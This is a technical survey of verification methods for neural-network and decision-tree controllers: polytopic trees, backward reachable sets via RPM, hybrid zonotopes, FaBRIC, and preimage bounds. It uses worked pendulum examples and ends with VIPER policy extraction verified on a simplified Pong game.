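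The theorem allows an unsafe chain to pass through the goal first. With the two-unit controller, a pendulum starting at rest at θ = 0.1159 bounces off the wall and passes through the goal box's range of angles, but its speed at step 31 is 0.5004, just above the permitted 0.5. It leaves that range at the next step and breaks the limit on the far side at step 47. A pendulum starting at rest at 0.11585 passes through the same cells and also breaks the limit at step 47, but its speed at step 31 is only 0.4989, so it has already reached the goal. By the plain definition, this second start is safe. The program can still put it in an unsafe polytope around the first start, because the program's constraints don't include the goal. Adding one inequality per step fixes this by keeping the chain on the same side of the goal box as the simulated state. At step 31, the added inequality would be ω ≤ −0.5.

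A smaller problem occurs at the limit itself. The slanted segment in the falling-pendulum example ends at (−0.12, 0), where the torque balances gravity and the pendulum never moves. An angle of −0.12 is still permitted, so this state is trapped, yet the program certifies it as unsafe. This happens because a linear program cannot express the strict inequality θ < −0.12, so the target is θ ≤ −0.12, which includes the limit. Moving the target outwards by a tiny margin solves this.

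The most serious gap is that the theorem doesn't cover a change made to the polytopes after the program is solved. A real machine moves continuously through the states between P_t and P_{t+1}, so Sadraddini and colleagues add x_{t+1} − x_t to G_t as an extra column. This lengthens the zonotope by a full step both forwards and backwards along the trajectory, so that it contains x_{t+1}. When the trajectory crosses a border between cells, x_{t+1} lies in a different cell from x_t, and the lengthened polytope cannot satisfy P_t ⊆ C_t. One can therefore only add the column after solving the program.

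Such a polytope can be wrong. A pendulum at rest at θ = 0.1155, pressed into the wall, is safe under the two-unit controller and enters the goal box at step 29. In the first step, the spring changes the pendulum's velocity from 0 to −0.161 while the angle stays the same, so the extra column stretches the polytope around this start to velocities between −0.161 and 0.161. The polytope therefore also labels a start at θ = 0.1155 with a velocity of 0.16 as safe. That start is unsafe because the pendulum moves deeper into the wall, comes off it faster, passes through the goal's angles too fast and breaks the limit on the far side.

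Elongation does not always cause such errors. For the falling pendulum, the column is (−0.005, 0.005), so moving along it leaves θ + ω unchanged. This sum is constant along a trajectory in that cell and alone determines whether the start is unsafe, so moving along the column cannot turn an unsafe start into a safe one, or the reverse. The column also turns the vertical segment, which has no volume, into a parallelogram with an area of 0.00015. This may be why Sadraddini and colleagues report that their polytopes always had non-zero volume, although they maximised the trace.

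### Does the map fill up?

The second theorem is probabilistic completeness. With probability one, the unlabelled part of the safe and unsafe regions shrinks to a set without interior. This holds if the sampler can pick a state from any set of non-zero volume, and if there is a constant λ > 0 such that, for any start in the interior of either region, the program has a non-zero chance of returning a P₀ with volume at least λ. The proof is by contradiction. If an unlabelled set with non-zero volume survived, a sample would eventually fall in it, and the new polytope would remove a volume of at least λ from it.

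If each success removed at least λ, only finitely many successes would fit into the permitted set, and the algorithm would complete the map in finitely many iterations. The pendulum shows that successes do not always remove that much. An unsafe start in the falling cell, close to the trapped states, has θ + ω = −0.12 − d for some small d. A polytope centred on this start must not cross the line θ + ω = −0.12, because the states on the other side are trapped. A zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so it must fit into a strip of width 2d in θ + ω, and its area is at most 0.48d. This area approaches zero as d does, so no fixed λ works for all starts.

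Letting the centre move is not enough here if the cells end at the limits, because all states in an unsafe polytope then leave the limits at the same step T. In this cell, the pendulum leaves at step T if d lies between 0.99ᵀ|ω| and 0.99ᵀ⁻¹|ω|. That interval is less than 0.004|ω| wide for T = 100 and less than a millionth of |ω| wide for T = 1,000. All states in a polytope must also follow the same sequence of cells until they leave, and there is no limit to the number of such sequences, although Sadraddini and colleagues argue that a uniform λ exists because there are finitely many cells.

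Even where a uniform λ exists, the proof counts all of P₀ as newly labelled, although part of it may overlap older polytopes.

The theorem holds if, for almost every start in either region, the program has some fixed chance of returning a polytope that contains a small disc around the start. The size of the disc may depend on the start, so this condition is much weaker than a uniform λ. There are only countably many discs inside either region with rational radii and rational centre coordinates. As long as one of these discs is entirely unlabelled, every iteration has a positive chance of sampling a state in it and labelling some of it, and this chance does not shrink as the trees grow. So with probability one, every such disc eventually contains some labelled states. Starts that need more than the maximum number of simulation steps can be labelled only after other branches cover states along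 their trajectories. Sadraddini and Tedrake handle these starts by induction in their 2018 proof.

Tedrake and colleagues use essentially this weaker condition. Their proof for LQR-trees needs only a funnel of positive radius around each trajectory. In one of their examples, the goal is reachable only from below a certain line, and the algorithm placed ever smaller funnels closer to that line. Sadraddini and Tedrake (2018) call it unreasonable to assume that every trajectory of a PWA system has a funnel with volume. One reason is that an inelastic impact can map a whole region of states onto a surface.

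Whether the weaker condition holds depends on the objective. For a typical start, each simulated state lies in the interior of its cell and the last one lies in the interior of the target, so a small enough disc around the start follows the same sequence of cells, and a suitable polytope exists. Maximising the trace, a + b, is not guaranteed to find one. For the start at (−0.1, −0.5), the optimum is a line segment. Some faster starts in the same cell get a box with area because the velocity limit stops b from growing. From (−0.115, −0.9), for example, the optimum is a = 0.003 and b = 0.1. Scaling a fixed box, as in the second row of the table, guarantees the weaker condition whenever some disc fits, because a small copy of the box then fits too.

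Neither version of the theorem gives a rate at which the starting states are labelled. The theorem also does not guarantee that the unlabelled area goes to zero, because a set without interior can still have area, like a fine dust spread over a region.

### The pendulum maps

Sadraddini and colleagues tested the algorithm only on the pendulum beside the wall. They trained decision trees of several depths to imitate one neural network, then verified the trees. The maps of safe and unsafe starting states were similar, except that the smallest tree, of depth 2, had a somewhat smaller safe region and a larger unsafe one. All the trees did well near the wall, because a constant torque is enough there. They did badly at negative angles and low velocities, where a few constant torques are too crude to bring the pendulum into the goal.

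The network that the trees imitated was too large for the algorithm to verify, so Sadraddini and colleagues instead trained very small networks on the output of an existing PWA controller. One had four layers of two ReLU units, and another had two layers of two units followed by two layers of one. The networks' unsafe regions were mostly larger than their safe ones. Their maps are the ones with the slim unsafe strip and the unlabelled patch where the pendulum keeps bouncing off the wall. The researchers found the bouncing only by inspecting the controller's behaviour themselves.

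For the largest of these networks, each linear program took less than 0.1 seconds on average. At that rate, the linear programs for the paper's map after 137 iterations would take at most about 14 seconds in total. The paper does not report total running times, which would also include simulation and sampling. It also does not report coverage percentages, so readers can see the coloured regions grow but cannot tell how many iterations a given coverage requires. Checking a thousand random states against the finished trees would have measured coverage to within about three percentage points.

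The 2018 paper did make such a check, for a controller that steers a bouncing ball to a given height. After 100 iterations, its tree had 1,049 polytopes and contained 359 of 500 random states. A separate optimisation showed that 416 of the 500 could reach the goal within 80 steps, so the tree covered about 86 per cent of those. This is encouraging for the general approach, but the polytopes came from a different program, and no neural network had divided the state space into small cells.

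Sadraddini and colleagues name small cells as the main limitation. Each polytope has to fit into one cell, so a complete map needs at least one polytope per cell. For the runway aircraft of Vincent and Schwager, that means more than 93,000 polytopes. The number of different sequences of cells that trajectories follow matters even more, because two starting states in the same cell need different polytopes if their trajectories later pass through different cells. Sadraddini and colleagues suggest training networks to have fewer and larger cells, or mapping only the region around a planned trajectory. The second option suits random sampling because the algorithm can draw its samples from that region.

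### Using maps to combine controllers

The unsafe and trapped parts of a map show where a second controller would help. The two-unit controller leaves a parallelogram of trapped states. A constant torque of 2, which is a decision tree with a single leaf, brings the pendulum from every state in the parallelogram into the goal box within half a second, at a speed of about 0.4 or less. A supervisor that uses this torque for starts in the parallelogram and the two-unit controller elsewhere therefore eliminates these trapped states without retraining.

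The second controller only has to bring the state into the first controller's certified safe region. The algorithm accepts any finite union of polytopes as a goal, so one can run it again with that region as the goal. A start labelled safe in this second run reaches the original goal if the supervisor uses the second controller until the state enters the first one's safe region, and the first controller from then on. Sadraddini and colleagues planned to build hierarchies of controllers in this way. The supervisor should not switch back, because the state may never reach the goal if control keeps passing between the two controllers. Tedrake and colleagues describe a similar problem in LQR-trees, where rechoosing the branch at every moment can make the controller chatter between branches. They trace the idea of chaining funnels to Burridge, Rizzi and Koditschek, who lacked a good way to compute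 the funnels of nonlinear systems.

Later work also combines verified controllers without computing a full map. In *Verified Compositions of Neural Network Controllers for Temporal Logic Control Objectives*, Wang, Kalluraya and Kantaros (2022) start with several trained networks, each of which steers a vehicle towards one region. A task might be to visit four regions in any order, but avoid the fourth until the vehicle has visited the first. They translate the task into an automaton, a graph whose edges are reach-avoid problems, and search it for a sequence of networks that completes the task. To check an edge, they enclose all the trajectories that start from a given set and require the whole enclosure to be in the next region at some step. That enclosure becomes the starting set for the next network. The vehicle's dynamics must be linear at each step, and because the enclosures are over-approximations,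 the search may reject a sequence that works.

*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (2024) also trains a collection of controllers, each for a subset of the starting states. The procedure lengthens the time horizon in stages. At each stage, a verifier finds the regions of starting states for which it cannot prove safety, and training continues on those regions. The specification only requires the system to avoid unsafe states, so a controller that leaves the pendulum motionless at the wrong angle would satisfy it.

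## How are safe starting states computed backwards from the goal?

Backward computation starts from the goal and finds all the states that reach it in one step, then all the states that reach those, and so on. The states that reach a target in exactly t steps form its t-step backward reachable set. Polytopic trees grow where random samples fall, whereas computing these sets exactly requires neither samples nor a starting set and can't miss a thin region. However, it may produce a very large number of polytopes.

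### One step back

Suppose that the closed loop follows x' = Mx + k in a cell C, and that the target is the polytope of all states y with Hy ≤ h. Substituting the rule into the inequality gives the states that land in the target:

x in C with HMx ≤ h − Hk.

These states form a polytope, possibly an empty one, and the union of these polytopes over all cells is the one-step backward reachable set. Computing it requires no matrix inverse, so the method works even where the closed loop flattens a cell onto a line. Vincent and Schwager explain that going forwards is harder, because describing the image of a cell by inequalities requires the inverse of M or, if M has none, a projection.

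For a reach-avoid specification, the computation must also exclude states whose trajectories violate a constraint before reaching the goal. Let S₀ be the goal, and let S_{t+1} consist of S_t and all states that satisfy the constraints and that the closed loop maps into S_t. Then S_t contains exactly the starting states from which the system reaches the goal within t steps without first violating a constraint.

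Take the pendulum with the two-unit controller and its goal box, |θ| ≤ 0.05 and |ω| ≤ 0.5. In the cell with no contact and s ≥ 0, the states that enter the box in one step satisfy

|θ + 0.01ω| ≤ 0.05 and |−0.05θ + 0.985ω| ≤ 0.5.

In the cell with s ≤ 0, the second condition becomes |0.99ω| ≤ 0.5. No state in the contact cell reaches the box in one step, because a pendulum at θ > 0.1 would need a velocity below −5 to do so. The one-step set therefore consists of two polytopes. It contains (0.054, −0.5), which is outside the box, but not (0.049, 0.5), which is inside the box and leaves it at the next step.

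For each cell and each of these two polytopes, the next step back computes the states in the cell that land in the polytope. The two-step set has four polytopes and the three-step set has six. With three cells, there could be up to 3, 9 and 27 polytopes after one, two and three steps, but most sequences of cells never occur. For example, the pendulum can only go from s > 0 to s < 0 while moving away from the wall, and can only go back while moving towards it, so it cannot cross the line and return within three steps.

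A closed loop with m cells can produce up to mᵗ polytopes after t steps. For the learned oscillator with 248 cells, this bound is about 10²⁴ after ten steps. The actual ten-step map has 33,946 cells, which is still a lot for a system with two state variables.

If a step back adds no new states, S_t already contains every safe start, and all other permitted states are unsafe or trapped. For the pendulum, every step back adds another sliver of states, because starts closer to the trapped state (−0.1, 0.05) need more and more steps to reach the box.

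### Walking from cell to cell

Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM), Vincent and Schwager's algorithm, finds the cells of a ReLU network and their preimages at the same time. It starts with the cell around one state and uses linear programs to discard that cell's redundant inequalities. Each remaining inequality defines a face shared with a neighbouring cell. The algorithm works out each neighbour's activation pattern, adds new patterns to a list and repeats the process for each listed pattern until the list is empty. All cells are connected through shared faces, so the algorithm finds every one.

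Crossing a face can switch more than one unit. In the six-unit network with inputs p and q from earlier, crossing the face q = 0 of the cell where 0 ≤ q ≤ p switches four units. Inside the cell, the first-layer units compute p, q and −q and are on, on and off, while the second-layer units are off, on and off. When q becomes negative, the second unit in the first layer turns off and the third turns on. In the second layer, the second unit turns off because its weighted sum is now zero, and the third turns on because it receives −q, which is now positive.

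Vincent and Schwager prove that a unit can switch only if its inequality in the present cell describes the face shared with the neighbouring cell or is trivial, such as 0 ≤ 0. All other units keep their state, so the algorithm doesn't have to search for the neighbour's pattern.

RPM computes a backward reachable set by intersecting each cell with the preimage of the target as soon as it finds the cell. If the target is a set of forbidden outputs, the algorithm can stop at the first non-empty intersection, which contains a counterexample. Earlier exact methods worked through the network layer by layer and produced no usable result until they finished.

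The effect appears in tests on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and 300 units. Vincent and Schwager checked four of them for the property that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Two networks violated the property. RPM found each violation in 0.01 seconds, while three other tools took between 0.7 and 6.7 seconds. For the two networks that satisfied the property, RPM had to visit all the cells and took 20 and 32 seconds. The best layer-by-layer method took about half as long, but Reluplex took 231 and 366 seconds. The tests cover only a single run of each network, with no closed loop.

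### When the closed loop is invertible

RPM can skip most of the cells if the closed loop is a homeomorphism (a continuous map with a continuous inverse). The preimage of a connected set is then connected, so once RPM has found one cell that intersects the preimage, it only has to explore the neighbours of intersecting cells.

A sufficient condition for the map to be a homeomorphism is that, for every r from 1 to the number of state variables, the determinant of the top-left r × r block of M is non-zero and has the same sign in all cells. The pendulum with the two-unit controller meets this condition. The top-left entry of M is 1 in every cell, and the determinants of the full matrices are 0.9855, 0.99 and 1.0855 in the three cells within the limits and 1.09 in the fourth, which lies outside them.

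For the learned oscillator, RPM explored only 2,735 of the 33,946 ten-step cells, and the running time fell from 16 minutes to one. Vincent and Schwager were surprised that several of their ordinarily trained networks were invertible. The shortcut needs care when the state has limits, because the limits can cut a connected preimage into separate pieces, and a search that starts in one piece will miss the others. This is harmless when computing a safe region, but missing part of an unsafe region could lead to a false proof.

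The closed-loop map of the camera-steered runway aircraft, which has 93,298 cells, is also invertible. The researchers used it to compute regions of attraction, which are sets of states whose trajectories converge to a stable fixed point. They found two stable fixed points and one unstable one. Around each stable point, they constructed a small polytope inside a single cell, where the affine rule alone is enough to prove convergence, and then computed 51 steps backwards from it.

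The computation stayed manageable because it went back one step at a time, instead of joining 51 copies of the network, and merged polytopes after every step. The final regions consist of 13,805 polytopes. At five steps per second, 51 steps represent about ten seconds of taxiing. The controller also has a weakness, because at most one of its two stable points can be the centreline with zero heading error. From some starts, the aircraft therefore settles somewhere else.

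The computation takes longer if the input is free, because each step must then eliminate the input from the inequalities. Vincent and Schwager computed the states from which some torque can keep a learned pendulum model within its limits forever. The model had only 217 cells, but the computation took 61 steps and ten hours. The resulting set consisted of 958 polytopes in three disconnected parts.

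### Storing a union without listing it

Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, avoid the list of polytopes altogether. A hybrid zonotope is the set of points

c + Gξ + Fβ, subject to Aξ + Bβ = b,

where each entry of ξ lies between −1 and 1 and each entry of β is either −1 or 1. The columns of G are the continuous generators and those of F are the binary ones. Fixing β leaves a convex piece, so a set with n binary generators can represent up to 2ⁿ pieces.

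The graph of a ReLU unit, the set of all pairs (y, max(0, y)), consists of two line segments. One binary generator can encode which segment applies. In the encoding of Zhang and colleagues, each unit adds 6 continuous generators, 1 binary generator and 5 constraints. Four of the constraints describe the two segments, and the fifth connects the unit to the layer before it. Combining the units gives the exact graph of the controller, the set of all pairs (x, u) with u = g(x).

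For a linear plant x' = Ax + Bu, the one-step backward reachable set of a target is then the set of all x for which (x, u) is in the graph and Ax + Bu is in the target. To write it down, one combines the generators of the graph and the target and adds one equation per state variable, which requires the next state to equal a point of the target. No one has to enumerate the cells. Repeating the step T times multiplies the number of generators and constraints by roughly T, so the description grows linearly even if the number of polytopes grows exponentially. (The paper's formal definition of the T-step set requires every state from step 1 onwards to lie in the target, but its recursion requires this only of the last one.)

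An earlier forward method by Zhang and Xu (2022), in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes*, grew exponentially with the number of units. *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) also achieves linear growth, with 4 continuous generators, 1 binary generator and 3 constraints per unit. Ortiz et al. note that the graph can be reused when the set of inputs changes.

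To find out whether any start in a set I reaches a forbidden set in t steps, Zhang and colleagues test whether I intersects the t-step backward reachable set. They drop the limits on ξ and solve a MILP that minimises its largest entry in absolute value. If the minimum exceeds 1, or no solution exists, the intersection is empty. The system is safe for T steps if and only if the intersection is empty for every t from 1 to T. The test is exact, but its hardest MILP has one binary variable per unit and step, like the direct encoding of a trajectory. Its advantage is that the backward sets don't depend on I, so one can reuse them for another starting set.

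In the paper's first example, a network with 12 units imitates the motion of a damped pendulum. Computing the backward reachable sets for all steps up to 50 took 0.891 seconds with hybrid zonotopes and 69.8 seconds with RPM. The times aren't directly comparable, because RPM returns a list of polytopes, whereas the hybrid zonotope is a formula from which a solver still has to extract the polytopes. The five-step set, for instance, has 60 binary variables, and only 31 of their roughly 10¹⁸ combinations satisfy the constraints.

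In the second example, the plant is a double integrator, a mass on a line whose state is its position and velocity, and the controller has 15 units and a limited output. Computing the sets for five steps took 0.007 seconds, while solving the MILPs took 0.560 seconds and proved that the mass avoids a small obstacle. Two older methods, which enclose each backward set in a box, gave a false alarm.

The method is restricted to linear plants, but it can still be applied to continuous PWA plants such as the pendulum. The pendulum's wall contributes −10 max(0, θ − 0.1) to the next velocity. If we treat max(0, θ − 0.1) as a second output of the controller network, the remaining plant is linear and the method applies without approximation. The three units then add 18 continuous generators, 3 binary generators and 15 constraints per step. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural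 Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2023) extends the method to smooth nonlinear plants by computing over-approximations.

### States that may reach a set, and states that must

If disturbances affect the plant, a state has many possible successors, so Akinwande, Katz and colleagues define two backward reachable sets. One contains the states that may reach a target in t steps, meaning that at least one of their possible trajectories is in the target at step t. The other contains the states that must reach it, meaning that all of their possible trajectories are in the target at step t. For example, suppose that at each step a gust can change the pendulum's velocity by up to 0.01 in either direction. A state whose undisturbed successor is (0, 0.495) may enter the goal box but is not certain to, because the actual velocity will be between 0.485 and 0.505. If the undisturbed successor has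 a velocity of 0.49 or less, the state must enter the box.

In a deterministic system each state has one successor, which is either in the target or not, so the two sets are the same. An exact method such as RPM can then use one kind of set for both halves of a reach-avoid proof. With disturbances or approximations, the two halves need different sets:

| Half of the proof | Set to compute | Safe direction of error | Test |
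|---|---|---|---|
| reach the goal | states that must reach the goal | under-approximation | all starts lie inside it |
| avoid the forbidden set | states that may reach the forbidden set | over-approximation | all starts lie outside it |

Computing too large a set for the first half could include a start that misses the goal, while computing too small a set for the second half could leave out a start that leads to a collision.

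States that must reach a union of polytopes are harder to compute than states that may reach it. A state may reach the union if it may reach any one of the polytopes, so the computation can treat each polytope separately. Doing the same for states that must reach the union would miss those with some possible successors in one polytope and the rest in another, because they are certain to reach the union but not certain to reach either polytope.

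### Meeting in the middle

*A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* notes that no scalable algorithm exists for directly computing backward reachable sets when the plant is nonlinear. FaBRIC, a later method by Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, approximates these sets with boxes. To get an outer box, it solves two MILPs per state variable to find the smallest and largest values the variable can have if the next state is in the target. The MILPs contain piecewise-linear bounds on the plant's curved dynamics, and these bounds are loose if the range of possible states is large. The algorithm therefore repeats the calculation, using each new box as the range, until a round shrinks the box by less than about 1 per cent or ten rounds have passed. For a PWA closed loop without disturbances, an exact MILP would give the tightest box in the first round.

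To get an inner box, the algorithm guesses a box inside the outer one and computes forwards from it. If an over-approximation of the next states lies entirely in the target, the guess is correct. There are three ways of guessing. SHARP shrinks the outer box towards its centre. CRISP and CLEAN both test sample points. CRISP looks for the largest box within the convex hull of the successful points, while CLEAN looks for the largest box that contains no unsuccessful points. A bad guess only wastes time, because the forward check rejects it.

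FaBRIC then computes most of the time steps forwards from the starting set and the last few backwards from the goal and the forbidden set. Every starting state reaches the goal if the last forward set lies inside the inner box. Every starting state avoids the forbidden set if no forward set overlaps it and the last forward set also lies outside all the outer boxes.

Tests of the method covered an actuated cart (TORA), a simple car model and a rotating aircraft body, all nonlinear, with three sizes of controller network for each. An older tool, HyBReach-MILP, was faster on the cart, but FaBRIC's refined outer boxes had about 3.5 times less volume. FaBRIC's boxes were over 40 times smaller for the car and over 2,900 times smaller for the aircraft, and they took less computation in both cases. HyBReach-MILP often ran into the time limit, which made its boxes looser. In six dimensions, a factor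 of 2,900 in volume makes each side slightly less than four times shorter.

BURNS, an existing tool for inner sets, found larger sets than FaBRIC for the cart but did not certify them. It found no set with non-zero volume for the other two plants. CRISP took about two to three minutes for the car. For the aircraft, CRISP took around 90 minutes and SHARP took about five hours.

For the complete verification, the comparison is with a forward analysis alone. Times are in seconds and cover the three network sizes.

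| Plant | State variables | Forward + backward steps | Forward analysis alone | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 4 | 15 + 5 | 2–3 | 10–17 | 6–9 |
| Car | 4 | 47 + 3 | 1,158–2,928 | 261–385 | 260–409 |
| Aircraft | 6 | 8 + 2 | 5,823–7,223 | 7,350–10,659 | 3,459–4,182 |

A single forward analysis proves both halves, so the last two columns should be added together for a fair comparison. On that basis, FaBRIC is 2.2 to 3.7 times faster for the car, although only three of the 50 steps run backwards. It takes about twice as long for the aircraft and 7.6 to 8.7 times as long for the cart. The researchers chose by hand how to divide the steps between forward and backward analysis, and leave automating that choice to future work. The evidence supports using backward analysis occasionally, but not as a general replacement for forward analysis. In *Closing the Loop*,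 published six months later, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett return to forward analysis with branch and bound, because MILP encodings do not scale to large networks.

### Preimages of larger networks

The bound-propagation methods that made forward verification fast also have backward versions. In *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages*, Kotha, Brix and colleagues (2023) use half-spaces to enclose a preimage, the set of inputs x whose outputs lie in the target. For each chosen direction c, they calculate a lower bound on c·x over this set. Solving a MILP would give the exact minimum, and relaxing the ReLU units to triangles turns the MILP into a linear program. Their algorithm, INVPROP, bounds the linear program through its dual, a maximisation problem in which any permitted values of the variables give a valid bound. This requires no solver and runs on a graphics processor.

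Ordinary bound propagation works poorly here because the input can be almost anything, which leaves the bounds on the hidden units very loose. Kotha and colleagues' INVPROP also uses the required output to tighten them. For example, suppose we want to know which states make the two-unit pendulum controller apply a torque of at least 1. The first unit can only lower the torque, so the second must output at least 0.1, which requires s ≤ −0.1. The first unit must then be off and the second on, so the calculation becomes exact. In a deep network, INVPROP has to repeat this tightening many times across all layers. After ten steps of a control benchmark, the repetition had reduced the enclosure's volume by four orders of magnitude.

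The algorithm reportedly produces enclosures over 2,500 times tighter than earlier ones for a double integrator, and 257 times tighter for a quadrotor with six state variables, in less than half the time. If these are ratios of volume, the quadrotor's enclosure is about 2.5 times narrower in each direction. The algorithm is now part of α,β-CROWN. A single enclosure is convex, so it fills any gap between separate parts of the preimage unless the verifier splits the input set first.

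*PREMAP* (2024) provides under-approximations as well. The method splits the inputs into parts and computes linear bounds on the output in each, as *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) describes. Take the bounds from earlier for s between −0.02 and 0.06,

−11.25s − 0.225 ≤ u ≤ −17.5s + 0.15,

and ask where the torque is at most −0.3. The upper bound guarantees this for s ≥ 0.0257, and the lower bound rules it out for s < 0.0067. The true boundary is s = 0.02, so the under-approximation covers 86 per cent of the true interval and the over-approximation is a third too long. Splitting at s = 0 makes both exact.

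On a vehicle-parking network, an exact method took over 3,100 seconds for each of four preimages and returned 7 to 20 polytopes. The approximations in *PREMAP* took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds and used three or four polytopes. The under-approximations covered 92 to 96 per cent of the true volume, and the over-approximations exceeded it by 6 to 10 per cent. INVPROP's over-approximations were slightly tighter and faster to compute.

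These results apply to single networks. Using them for a closed loop requires including the plant in the network, as Kotha and colleagues do for the double integrator, and the errors then accumulate from step to step. Computing exact preimages is #P-hard, so it remains infeasible for large networks. In *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025) instead use randomised decision trees to propose regions of the preimage, and they guarantee with high confidence that only a small part of each region lies outside the preimage.

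### Backward sets or forward samples?

Forward sampling, as in the polytopic trees of Sadraddini and colleagues, differs from the three backward methods mainly in what it stores and what remains if the computation stops early.

| Method | Exactness | Memory | Result if stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPM | exact | an activation pattern for every cell visited; finished polytopes can go to disk | a valid part of the backward set |
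| Hybrid zonotopes | exact | matrices that grow linearly with the number of steps | sets for the completed steps, but no verdict from an unfinished MILP |
| FaBRIC | over- and under-approximations | boxes for each step | valid boxes, but no proof until the two directions meet |
| Polytopic trees | under-approximations of the safe and unsafe regions | a zonotope for every state of every stored trajectory | all branches found so far |

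If RPM computes only part of the safe region, the states in that part are still safe. Part of the unsafe region is enough to give a counterexample, but it does not prove that the remaining states avoid the forbidden set.

Forward sampling works better when trajectories visit only a small fraction of the cells, because it never has to compute the rest. RPM, by contrast, took 44 hours to list the cells of the runway model before it could compute the first backward step. Backward methods are better at finding rare failures. If one starting state in a million leads to a collision, a sampler needs about a million attempts to find it, while a backward computation begins at the collision and reaches that state directly.

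## Are decision trees easier to verify than neural networks?

Small decision trees usually take less time to verify than the neural networks they imitate, but the advantage can disappear if the controller keeps switching between actions. Much of the evidence also comes from comparing a tree with a network that computes a different function, and studies often verify the two with different tools.

A tree has just one cell per leaf. If every test involves a single coordinate, a verifier only has to compare numbers to find which actions the tree can choose on a box of states, whereas for a network it has to bound every hidden unit. People can also read a small tree. Schilling and colleagues verified one for the cart-pole, a standard test problem in which a cart moves left or right to balance a pole hinged on top. Their tree pushes the cart left if the pole leans left by at least 0.014 radians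 or is turning left at 0.201 radians per second or more, and otherwise pushes it right.

Constant leaves make the actions coarse, which is why the pendulum trees of Sadraddini and colleagues did badly on the side away from the wall. The jumps between leaves are a bigger problem for a verifier. For example, a tree with a single test might apply no torque to the pendulum if ω ≤ 0 and a torque of −4 otherwise. If the verifier starts from the box with θ between 0.06 and 0.08 and ω between −0.1 and 0.1, the test cuts the box in two. One step later, the first half has velocities from −0.094 to 0.008 and the second from −0.034 to 0.068, so the test cuts both halves again. The verifier now has four pieces to follow, and after another step it has seven.

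With the wall included, the closed loop has four cells under this tree and three under the two-unit network. Under the network, the same starting box stays inside one cell for at least 17 steps, so a single zonotope follows it exactly. The tree is harder to verify because its torque pushes the velocity back across the tree's threshold soon after it has crossed. How often a set of states straddles a border can therefore matter more than the number of cells.

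### Copying a network into a tree

Reinforcement learning works well for neural networks but poorly for trees, so a common approach is to train a network first and then fit a tree to its behaviour. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced an algorithm for this called VIPER. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current controller and record the states it visits. The network is in control in the first round, and the latest tree in all later ones.
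2. Compute the network's action in each of these states, and add the results to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training set from the data, favouring states where a wrong action costs a lot.
4. Fit a new tree to the training set with CART, a standard algorithm for learning trees.

At the end, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. Step 1 runs the tree itself because its mistakes lead to states that the network never visits, and the data must include the right actions in those states too. This technique comes from DAGGER, an older imitation method.

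The weighting in step 3 is new. Let V(s) be the total future reward from state s if the network stays in control, and let Q(s, a) be the total if the first action is a and the network takes over afterwards. VIPER draws s with a probability proportional to

V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions a. Suppose that the network would earn 100 from each of two states, and that the worst action reduces this to 98 in the first and to 0 in the second. The weights are 2 and 100, so the second state appears 50 times as often in the training set. A small tree that cannot imitate the network everywhere will then sacrifice accuracy in states like the first. With more than two actions, the weight can exaggerate, because the tree's actual mistake may be milder than the worst one.

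Bastani and colleagues use the example of a corridor to show that counting a controller's mistakes is not enough to judge it. A side exit near the left end gives a reward of T, and the right end gives a slightly smaller one. The best controller goes left and takes the exit. A controller that always goes left differs from the best one in only one state, but it misses the exit and gets no reward. A controller that always goes right differs in almost every state and still gets nearly the full reward.

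They also prove that the weighting gives a better bound on the reward lost through imitation. The theorem requires a convex loss function, which trees do not have, so it does not apply to VIPER. The evidence for VIPER is experimental. On a version of the video game Pong in which the controller receives positions and velocities instead of images, the smallest trees that reached a given score were:

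| Score (maximum 21) | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAGGER |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Later work extended VIPER to mixtures of several trees, in *MoËT* (2019), and to several agents acting together, in *MAVIPER* (2022).

### Does the paddle ever miss?

Bastani and colleagues had no model of the original Pong's dynamics, so they wrote a simpler version with piecewise-linear dynamics and proved a decision tree correct for that version. A ball bounces without friction off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high. At the bottom, a paddle eight units long moves left, moves right or stays still, and the game ends if the ball gets past it. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position.

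The paddle should never miss, however long the game lasts, but a proof needs to cover only 40 steps. The ball's vertical speed is at least 1 and never changes, so the ball needs at most 40 steps to cross the screen and come back. If every ball that starts in the upper half returns to the upper half within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from there, and the game never ends. Bastani and colleagues gave the negation of this claim to Z3, an SMT solver. (The formula printed for the dynamics joins the rules of the different cells with "or", which would allow any next state. It should join them with "and", and the successful proofs suggest that the software did so.)

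The original network earned the maximum reward in 50 test games. VIPER extracted a tree with 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, which also played perfectly in tests. But Z3 found a starting position from which the tree loses. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillates and can miss it.

Examining this counterexample led to two ways to repair the system. One was to add a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the region where the tree had chosen badly. The other was to lengthen the paddle from eight units to nine. With either change, Z3 proved in just under five seconds that the controller never loses.

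A proof about the tree does not apply to the network it imitates, because the two can behave differently in exactly the states where one of them fails. The network did not lose from the starting state where the tree lost, and Bastani and colleagues point out that they could not know whether it lost from others. To benefit from the proof, an engineer therefore has to control the machine with the tree instead of the network.

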